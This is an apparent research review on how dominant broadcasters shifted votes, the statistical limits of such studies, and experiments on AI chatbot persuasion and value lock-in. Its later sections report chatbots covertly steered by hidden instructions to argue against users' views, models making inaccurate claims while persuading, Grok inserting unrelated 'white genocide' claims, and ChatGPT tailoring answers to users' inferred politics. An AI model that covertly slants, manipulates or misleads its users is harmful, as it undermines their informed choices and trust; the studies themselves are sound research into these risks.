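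The effect was largest among viewers who already had strong pro-Russian views. Among those with strong pro-Western views, it was weaker and, to some extent, went in the opposite direction. The Bayesian example can explain most of this if some viewers trust Russian television more than others. Someone who thinks it is 90% honest should change their beliefs a lot, while someone who thinks it would say the same thing whatever happened should not change them at all. The opposite effect needs a further explanation, such as viewers taking a Russian denial as a sign that the accusation is true.

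Serbian public radio backfired even more clearly in Croatia, which had fought Serb forces in the early 1990s. Its programmes were for Serbs in Serbia, but many Croats near the border listened, mostly for the non-political content. Stefano DellaVigna, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, found more votes for extreme Croatian nationalists and more anti-Serb graffiti in villages with good reception. In a laboratory experiment, hearing Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs. The listeners seem to have taken offence, since merely discounting the programmes would not have made them more hostile.

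People differ in how much they trust a controlled source. A government's supporters may believe a station that its opponents ignore or resent, and a monopoly broadcasts to both. This limits how much a monopoly can gain from having no rivals, because removing the competition does not make the opponents trust the station that remains.

### When a rival appears or disappears

In May 2007 the government of Hugo Chávez refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular Venezuelan channel that supported the opposition. A pro-government channel took over its frequency overnight. Brian Knight and Ana Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, used television ratings to track how viewers responded. The replacement drew a smaller audience than RCTV had, and viewership rose for Globovisión, the only opposition channel still on the air.

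Knight and Tribin then compared places that could receive Globovisión with places that could not. After the closure, Chávez's approval and electoral support fell in places with the signal relative to places without it. Closing a rival broadcaster apparently reduced support for the government where viewers could switch to another one.

A government might still want to close both channels, because in the same comparison Chávez did relatively better where viewers had no opposition channel left. Part of the difference could come from anger at the closure itself, which Globovisión would have kept in the news. This would fit the version of the Bayesian example where closing a critical station counts as bad news. The comparison also cannot show whether his support rose in places without Globovisión or just fell by less.

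Italians reacted similarly to a new choice, with many leaving Berlusconi's newscasts for digital entertainment channels. But a rival can also have little effect because hardly anyone wants it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to an uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on the foreign news sites that the government blocks.

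Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit those sites by rewarding them for answering quiz questions about the news there. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They became better informed about events that the Chinese media censor, trusted their government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. The changes were large and lasted until the end of the study. Students with access passed on some of what they learned, but too little to inform many of the students without access.

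This is the best evidence that a lack of rivals affects what each person believes. Chen and Yang assigned access and encouragement at random, so differences between the students cannot explain the result. The students had grown up with censored news, and their opinions changed considerably once they read uncensored news. Many presumably already knew that the government censors the news, so that knowledge did not make up for the missing information. As in the Bayesian example, they may have discounted official good news, but they could not update on bad news they had never heard.

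Access to a rival does not always create competition. For most students given free access to uncensored media but no encouragement to use it, the censored media stayed as dominant as before. East Germans watched Western television without encouragement, but it did not turn them against their government, as foreign news did to the students who followed it. This may be because East Germans watched mostly entertainment.

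### Larger audiences or larger effects

A dominant broadcaster's clearest advantage is the size of its audience. Suppose a party would win 45% of the vote without its station, and the station persuades 8% of the listeners who would not otherwise have voted for the party. If 17% of voters listen, about the share of Americans who had watched Fox News in the past week in 2000, the party gains 0.08 × 0.17 × 0.55, or about 0.7 percentage points. If 85% listen, it gains 3.7 points. With the smaller audience, the station would need a persuasion rate of 40%, rather than 8%, to produce the same gain.

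Whether dominance also increases the effect on each listener depends on what that listener would do if there were a rival. It probably does for people like the Beijing students who were encouraged to read rival news and changed their minds after reading it. It makes no difference for people who would ignore a rival. It may make the station less persuasive to committed opponents, if they resent losing a channel they trusted.

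Persuasion rates average over all these people, which may be why they are no higher for monopolies than for broadcasters with rivals. The average effect per listener could be somewhat larger without rivals, but the existing estimates are too imprecise to show it. A monopoly's more certain gains are a larger audience and the ability to keep some facts from people who would have acted on them.

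## What comparisons between places cannot show

Comparing places with good and poor reception cannot show the effect of anything a broadcaster changes across the whole country at once, even if hills distribute its signal as randomly as a lottery would. For example, when a government keeps a story off the only national station, people in both kinds of place miss it, so comparing them would not reveal how the omission affected either group.

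### The missing nationwide effect

Suppose a party would win 30% of the vote without a certain station. The station reaches half the country's towns, and everyone there listens. People across the country discuss its programmes, and other politicians begin to treat the party's ideas as respectable. Together, these effects add 10 percentage points to the party's vote in every town. Listening adds another 2 points in the towns with a signal, so the party wins 42% there and 40% elsewhere.

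The true national effect is 11 points, but a researcher who compares the towns finds an effect of only 2 points and, since half the country listens, would naturally estimate the national effect at 1 point. Studying more towns would only make the 2-point estimate more precise, and placebo tests on earlier elections would not reveal the error.

Local effects can also cancel out nationally. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, Strömberg (2004) found that American counties with many radio listeners received more money from a major New Deal relief programme, even after he adjusted for poverty and unemployment. He attributes this to governments favouring informed voters. If the programme's total budget was fixed, the extra money must have come from other counties, so radio changed who got relief but not how much the country spent. The second row of the table gives an invented example.

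| | Without the station | Places with a signal | Places without | Gap | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the party | 30% | 42% | 40% | 2 points | 11 points |
| Relief per person, fixed budget | $100 | $101 | $99 | $2 | $0 |

Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem. In the notation of *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides on the subject, the outcome in place i is

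y_i = α + β × x_i + γ × X + ε_i

Here x_i is exposure in that place, X is average exposure across the country, and ε_i is everything else that affects the outcome. Comparing places reveals β, but X is the same everywhere, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from the starting level α. The national effect is (β + γ) × X. In the voting example β is 2, γ is 20 and X is 0.5, which gives 11 points. In the relief example γ is −2, so the national effect is zero.

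Researchers can sometimes recover the missing part by following places over time. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, illustrate their method with American government spending. When national spending jumps, Virginia gets more of the increase than Wisconsin. If Virginia's output then rises relative to Wisconsin's by the amounts that local estimates predict, national spending has probably jumped, and the researchers can check how the whole country's output changed. They learned little about the national effect of government spending from annual data on states, but using quarterly data on counties, they found that stock market wealth had a large national effect on employment.

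This approach needs many national shocks, and a dominant broadcaster usually provides only one or two. The Nazis took over German radio once, in the same weeks that they began arresting their opponents, so nobody can use timing alone to separate the nationwide effects of the takeover from those of the arrests.

A more modest approach treats the local effect as a lower or upper limit on the overall effect. Matthes and colleagues point to work by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich on when this is justified. If talk and imitation spread a station's message to other places, the local effect understates the overall effect. If rivals respond by campaigning harder everywhere, the local effect overstates it. Both are plausible for most broadcasters, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

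The national totals for Germany, Italy and Rwanda leave out any responses that were nationwide. If Italian politicians copied Berlusconi's simple language because it worked on television, voters heard it in every town, whatever signal they had in 1985. If the East German government changed its policies because most citizens watched Western television, those changes applied in Dresden too. Yanagizawa-Drott included spillovers between villages in Rwanda, but only up to ten kilometres apart. With his method, he could not detect whether RTLM affected the national leadership or how militias behaved throughout the country.

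### Neighbouring places resemble each other

Nearby towns tend to have similar incomes, religions and voting habits, and they often have similar reception. When two things both change gradually from place to place, their patterns can match by chance, much as two unrelated prices can rise together for years. If a researcher counts every town as independent evidence, a chance match can look like strong proof that the broadcasts had an effect.

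Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raised this problem about studies that trace modern attitudes or incomes to events centuries ago. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, show how serious it can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each two unrelated characteristics that varied smoothly from place to place, about as much as real data do. Then they tested whether one characteristic predicted the other.

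The t-statistic, the usual measure of statistical strength, is the estimate divided by its standard error. If towns are independent, chance produces a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value about 5% of the time. In the simulations, without any correction for location, 38% of the t-statistics were above 2 and 8% were above 4. Because neighbouring towns resembled each other, the variance of a characteristic's average was about 20 times what it would have been with independent towns. The 250 towns therefore gave only about as much information about an average as 12 independent ones would have.

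Conley and Kelly re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies. They adjusted for broad geographical patterns and treated the data as a few large regions, usually four, rather than many separate places. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. The problem affects the size of the estimates as well as their margins of error. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly found that basic checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects in 25 studies by more than half.

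None of the 30 studies is about broadcasting, but Adena and colleagues relied on one of them to identify the cities where radio backfired. That study, by Voigtländer and Voth, links medieval pogroms to antisemitism under the Nazis, and its result stayed statistically significant when Conley and Kelly added simple geographical trends. They stress that a result can lose its significance even if the effect is real, because the data may be too weak to show it.

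Researchers who study broadcasters usually reply that they compare places within small areas, which removes broad regional patterns. This reply is convincing for Italy, where Durante and colleagues compared municipalities within electoral districts with a median area of 527 square kilometres, or a square about 23 kilometres on a side. Their result also held when they used an earlier method of Conley's to allow for correlation between nearby places. That method still gave too many false positives in Conley and Kelly's simulations, mainly because places resembled each other over long distances, but comparing places within small districts removes much of that resemblance.

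In Germany, radio signals varied over longer distances, but Adena and colleagues' placebo tests on earlier votes gave few significant results. If signal strength often matched voting patterns by chance, far more of these tests should have been significant. The tests are not fully independent, since districts tend to vote similarly from one election to the next, but they are still reassuring.

East Germany is the hardest case because nearly every study compares the same two corners of the country with the rest. Comparisons within small areas are impossible for most of the country, and dividing it into four large regions would leave very little to compare.

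### Persuasion rates for whom?

An instrumental variable estimate describes only compliers, the people whose exposure depends on the signal. It therefore leaves out enthusiasts who would put up a tall aerial to get a weak station and people who would ignore a strong one.

A newspaper experiment shows how misleading a persuasion rate can be when there are few compliers. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen households free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* re-examines 701 participants and counts people as exposed if they read a newspaper at least several times a week.

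1. Among people offered the *Post*, 34.6% voted for the Democrat, compared with 29.6% of the others, a gap of 5.0 points.
2. The offer raised the share who read a newspaper regularly from 49.9% to 56.3%, a gap of 6.4 points.
3. Dividing 5.0 by 6.4 gives 0.78. About 70% of people not offered the paper did not vote Democratic, and 0.78/0.70 gives a persuasion rate of about 110%.

A rate above 100% is impossible. The last step is wrong because the compliers differed from everyone else. The data imply that about 96% of them would not have voted Democratic without the newspaper, so the correct calculation for them is 0.78 divided by 0.96, which gives 81%. But they made up only about 6% of the sample, and the 80% confidence interval for this estimate runs from 12% to 100%. For the whole sample, the same data only narrow the persuasion rate to between 7% and 63%.

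DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a rate of 10.9% for this experiment, which is within that range, but they count everyone who accepted the subscription as exposed. Both definitions are acceptable. For German radio, nobody even knows how many people listened to each set, so the published rates depend on a guess at that number.

Researchers can avoid guessing the size of the audience by calculating a minimum rate. If the message put nobody off, the persuasion rate for the whole population must be at least

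(yT − yC)/(1 − yC)

As before, yT and yC are the shares of people who show the behaviour in places with and without good access to the message. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* compares this minimum with published rates for several American studies of turnout.

| Message | Gap in exposure | Published rate | Minimum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven | 28 points | 15.6% | 4.3% |
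| Phone calls by a youth campaign | 74 points | 20.4% | 15.0% |
| Newspapers | 25 points | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Television, which reduced turnout | 80 points | 4.4% | 3.5% |

The published rate is close to the minimum when access to a message greatly changes exposure, and three or four times the minimum when it does not. Data on who was exposed can lower the maximum but not raise the minimum.

The assumption that nobody reacts against the message is doubtful for propaganda, which put off some listeners in Croatia and probably in tolerant German cities. Suppose a station wins over ten people in every hundred and drives away six. The comparison shows a gain of only four, so a small average effect can hide many changes of mind in opposite directions. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that even when some people react against the message, the usual ratio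 gives a minimum for the share persuaded, provided the overall effect is not negative.

One way to narrow the range is to use continuous variation in signal strength. If this variation moved listening from almost nobody to almost everybody, researchers could estimate the rate at each level and average the results to get the rate for the whole population. They would also need data on what each person heard and did, which the studies of NTV in Russia and Serbian radio in Croatia have. In Germany, predicted radio subscriptions varied too little between districts for this approach.

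The other approach is to assume the direction of an effect rather than its size. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, apply it to televised presidential debates, without needing a natural experiment. They find that even the largest persuasion rates consistent with the data are modest. A range can therefore be useful when a limit is enough and an exact figure isn't needed.

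### Striking results are easier to publish

Journals prefer significant results, and researchers may not write up the rest. This makes published effects too large on average, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a station's true effect is 0.3 percentage points, and many teams measure it with a standard error of 0.4 points. An estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 0.78 points from zero. About 11% of the teams would find a significant positive effect, and their estimates would average roughly 1 point, more than three times the true effect. Fewer than 1% would find a significant negative effect.

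If only the significant results were published, about 97% of them would have the right direction, but all of them would greatly exaggerate the size of the effect. Barely significant results deserve the most suspicion, including the estimates for RTLM coverage and for attacks on foreigners in East Germany. The Mediaset estimate for 1994 is more than three and a half times its standard error, so selective publication probably inflated it less.

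It is normally hard to get a large t-statistic just by choosing among analyses, so a large one is good evidence that a result did not arise that way. That evidence is weaker for geographical data, because Conley and Kelly's simulations show that two variables with unrelated geographical patterns can easily produce a large t-statistic.

The usual remedy is to gather many studies and check whether the small, imprecise ones report larger effects than the precise ones, a common sign that disappointing results are missing. This is feasible for radio and television dramas. Groves and Green assembled 377 findings from 77 experiments on the persuasive effects of narrative radio, television and film, some of it made mainly to educate. The check is not feasible for dominant broadcasters, because there are only a handful of cases and researchers cannot repeat historical ones, such as the Weimar Republic,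 to get more data.

Researchers can still return to old cases with better data. When they have, they have mostly found smaller effects, as with Fox News, or effects that are no longer significant, as with participation in the Rwandan genocide. Journals have also published some null results, including those on Hitler's speeches.

### Which findings survive

These conclusions hold up reasonably well:

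- German radio worked against the Nazis before 1933 and for them once they controlled it, although the evidence for 1933 is weaker.
- Early access to Mediaset increased the vote for Forza Italia. The result is well beyond the threshold for significance and comes from comparisons within small areas.
- West German advertising affected what East Germans bought after reunification, since the differences followed the amount of advertising for each type of product.
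- The same broadcast can attract some people and repel others, so an average effect may hide larger changes in both directions.

These do not:

- Precise national totals, such as 2.9 points for the Nazis in March 1933, 51,000 participants in Rwanda or 1.5 points for Forza Italia. Each assumes that the broadcaster changed nothing across the whole country at once.
- Rankings of broadcasters by persuasion rate, because the uncertainty about audiences and compliers is often larger than the differences between the rates.
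- The exact size of any effect that is barely significant.
- The claim that a broadcaster hardly mattered because places with and without its signal behaved alike. It may have changed both.

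## What experiments show about the influence of AI models

Researchers can measure an AI model's influence by randomly assigning people to talk either to a persuasive chatbot or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. They do not need hills or borders to separate people who were exposed from people who were not, as in studies of broadcasters. But they usually pay participants to discuss a topic the participants might never have raised themselves, so a large effect per conversation is little evidence of how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

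### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest effects come from chatbots that researchers have instructed to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such chatbots with several groups of human persuaders. In three experiments, 4,055 people rated British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed them by text with a person or an AI model, and rated them again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

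| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 points |

A shift of 13 points on this scale could come from many people each moving a little, so it does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. But among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

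Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted supporters directly, which makes their results easier to interpret. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In August 2025, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots increased opposition to raising the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement tested in an earlier study. However, the chatbots had more time to persuade people. They typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges, while the videos lasted a minute or less.

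Views of well-known politicians seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), the same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

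Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They may have resisted more than unsuspecting users would, or paid closer attention than voters do in a real campaign.

### Persuasion by volume

AI models seem to owe much of their advantage to how much information they produce. In the contest with human experts, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to the debaters' length and speed. This cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and these models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

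An earlier set of experiments had pointed the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- Instructing it to use facts and evidence, instead of just telling it to be persuasive, raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
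- Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.
- Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points.
- Different versions of the same model, GPT-4o, differed by 3.5 points because of later training by its developer, OpenAI.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their conversation partner had made things up.

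Chen and colleagues, however, used the same instruction about facts and found no overall benefit. It reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11, while the effects of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 rose slightly. The volume of facts may matter most when a model does not already have a better approach. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to take concrete action, and conversations that did this were associated with larger changes of opinion. But the study did not assign this approach at random, and a model may urge action mainly when a person already seems receptive.

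### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the United States, about a third of the effect on views of the presidential candidates remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a 2026 experiment in which changes in moral judgments were still measurable after two weeks, but the result is fragile because the experiment had only about 50 participants.

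The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Judging by these figures, persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about a seventh of the AI effect remained. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. The follow-ups also don't show what happens to people who talk to the same model every week.

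### From opinions to actions

Signing a petition or giving money takes more commitment than ticking a box in a survey. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

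Chatbots also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. About 4.5 months later, participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

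In the petition experiments, the instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign. They raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

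They also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A chatbot can therefore get people to act on views they already hold, as RTLM may have done, without persuading anyone new.

### A slant that nobody asked for

A company that wanted to influence the public through a popular chatbot would have to reach people who had come for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla set out to reproduce this situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

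For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only when it seemed natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the same service without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

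| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |
| Increase in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

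Part of the tenfold gap in attitudes arose because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Even fewer people would have seen it mentioned if changes to the service halfway through the experiment had not encouraged them to talk about the economy.

A short calculation separates rarity from the weakness of the messages:

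1. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who had such a conversation because of the instructions.
2. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, which is still about five times as large.

Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and something else for a factor of about five. In a typical conversation with hidden instructions, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Many of the hidden messages also came days or weeks before the final survey, whereas the effect of the open conversation was measured immediately afterwards. Among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up naturally in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden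 instructions had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. These people were not a random group, but the larger effect suggests that some of the influence had faded for others.

The estimate of 0.034 has a 95% interval that begins at zero, so much of it could be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up. People whose earlier conversations left more openings for the arguments encountered more of them but did not change their minds more, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain in persuasion from repetition.

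A determined company could go further than these instructions by training a model to be persuasive or having it draw on biased sources. It could also have the model raise a subject more often, but users might object. Even the cautious version in this experiment made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, though they did not use it noticeably less during the study.

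### When people raise the subject themselves

Hidden instructions had more effect when the subject was certain to come up. In the third week of the same study, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had instructions to present social media favourably to some participants, and it gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version improved attitudes to social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

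This is the better guide to how a slanted model could affect people who ask it about a political question. The effect was about half that of the openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and five times that of the hidden arguments. Slant can therefore matter a good deal on subjects people often ask about, but very little on subjects they never mention.

Research on this kind of influence began with writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant that suggested text and that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the views the writers reported in a later survey.

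Later work moved from opinions to choices. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that biased AI can influence people's political decisions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of political values. The chatbots changed attitudes on average, but some people with extreme views became more entrenched, which resembles the backfire found in some studies of broadcasting. The evidence for this entrenchment comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations rather than a comparison of randomly chosen groups.

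### Does AI make opinions more alike?

If millions of people wrote with the same slanted assistant, their posts would share its slant and reach readers who never used it. But a chatbot can give different people different answers. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred. When it had no information about the user, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users.

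A broadcaster cannot do this. A model that adapts to its users may reinforce their differences instead of moving them all in one direction.

Evidence from one online platform also suggests that AI models do not always make opinions more uniform. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) treats the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a natural experiment. It finds that political comments on the platform became more polarised in their positions but less hostile in tone after the launch. The tone of public debate may therefore have become more uniform while opinions moved apart.

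ChatGPT became available to everyone at about the same time, so the researchers compared the period around the launch with the previous year. A US midterm election three weeks before the launch could have affected the result, so they also tested false launch dates to rule out such influences. The study measured people's posts rather than their beliefs, and some users may only have posted more than before.

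Different companies' models could also act as one source if they all leaned the same way. Chen and colleagues ran a limited test of this in their second experiment, in November 2025. They assigned 6,157 people to a control group or to a model that argued against their existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. The table shows how far each model moved opinion, in percentage points.

| Model | Arguing for the more Democratic position | Arguing for the more Republican position |
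|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 8 |

All four models were about twice as persuasive in one direction as in the other. This could reflect something the models have in common, such as similar training material. But the two columns cover different people, because only those who opposed a policy heard arguments for it. Conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade on these two issues.

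According to Waldron, Lin and colleagues found another imbalance, with chatbots in all three countries making more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates than left-leaning ones. Neither result shows how closely the models agree when people ask an ordinary question about a contested issue. Their agreement on such questions would be a better measure of whether they act as a single source, because most users do not instruct a chatbot to argue for one side.

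### Evidence from real elections

Voters have begun to ask chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. But nobody knows how many votes such advice has changed. The persuasion experiments recorded opinions, intentions, signatures or donations, not votes. No study appears to have used a national ban, an outage or a change in a model's behaviour to measure an effect on votes.

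Velez and colleagues describe one such change in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Researchers would still need a comparison group to measure the effect of such an episode.

Some experiments have tested AI models designed to inform voters rather than persuade them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians either a chatbot based on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide around the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions about the proposals. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their usual sources, those who used an AI voter guide reported a stronger intention to vote and chose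 candidates closer to their own policy views. An AI model can therefore influence which candidate people choose by helping them act on opinions they already hold.

The field evidence is better for elections affecting how people use AI than for the reverse. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compares eight US states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. A primary raised the share of Claude conversations that were about politics by about 20%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the result of the 2024 presidential election led people to discuss politics more with AI, in the United States and abroad.

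### How dominant any one model is

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Free Systems, and about a quarter use them every day, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). No single model could therefore have reached more than about a quarter of American adults daily in September 2026. Even the most popular chatbot is less dominant than radio was in Rwanda or television was in Italy, although its audience may well be larger than that of most news channels.

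The most detailed data on political use come from Claude, which has a much smaller audience. In three surveys that Epoch AI conducted with the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026, between 3.0% and 4.4% of American adults said they had used Claude in the past week. Its users may also ask about different things than users of other chatbots do.

Estimates of how often people talk to Claude about politics depend heavily on the definition.

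| What the conversation concerned | Share of US conversations with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | Late September |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | Late September |
| Politics and public records | About 0.5% | April and May |
| A request for a voting recommendation | About 0.01% | Late September |

The September figures come from Anthropic, which develops Claude and analysed 250,000 conversations. Velez and colleagues cite them as a sign that opportunities for political persuasion are rare. The spring figure comes from Free Systems, which also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Most provided an explanation, an analysis or a summary.

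A small share of conversations can still add up over a year. Someone who has ten conversations a week with an AI model has 520 a year. At the September rates, about three of them would concern elections or voting, and about 30 would touch on politics, public policy or social issues. A slant in every answer about public affairs would therefore have about ten times as many chances to influence that person as a slant confined to elections.

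## What broadcast effect sizes imply for a widely used AI model

A slant in a popular AI model's answers could matter even if each answer has little effect, because people may consult the model for many years. If a model with imperfect values answers a large share of a population in the same way over that time, their values could drift towards its own. For this to happen, the answers must change some people's minds, the changes must last long enough to add up, and the model's values must stay the same.

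Researchers call the end state lock-in, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines as a state in which some set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent, while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. This kind of lock-in works by changing what people believe. A better-known argument concerns power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence could preserve a set of values almost perfectly and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. That could happen without persuading anyone, so evidence about broadcasting has little bearing on it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument and calls his main discussion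 of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### A ceiling, a floor or a poor guide

Even with a monopoly of radio, the Nazis gained only an estimated 2.9 percentage points of the vote from it in March 1933. RTLM accounted for a tenth or less of participation in the Rwandan genocide, and Mediaset's entertainment for about 1.5 points of the Italian vote in 1994. An AI model may have a smaller effect, because its users can easily switch to a rival and it has no police force behind it. But these estimates don't set an upper limit, because they leave out any nationwide effects and none of them covers a lifetime of exposure.

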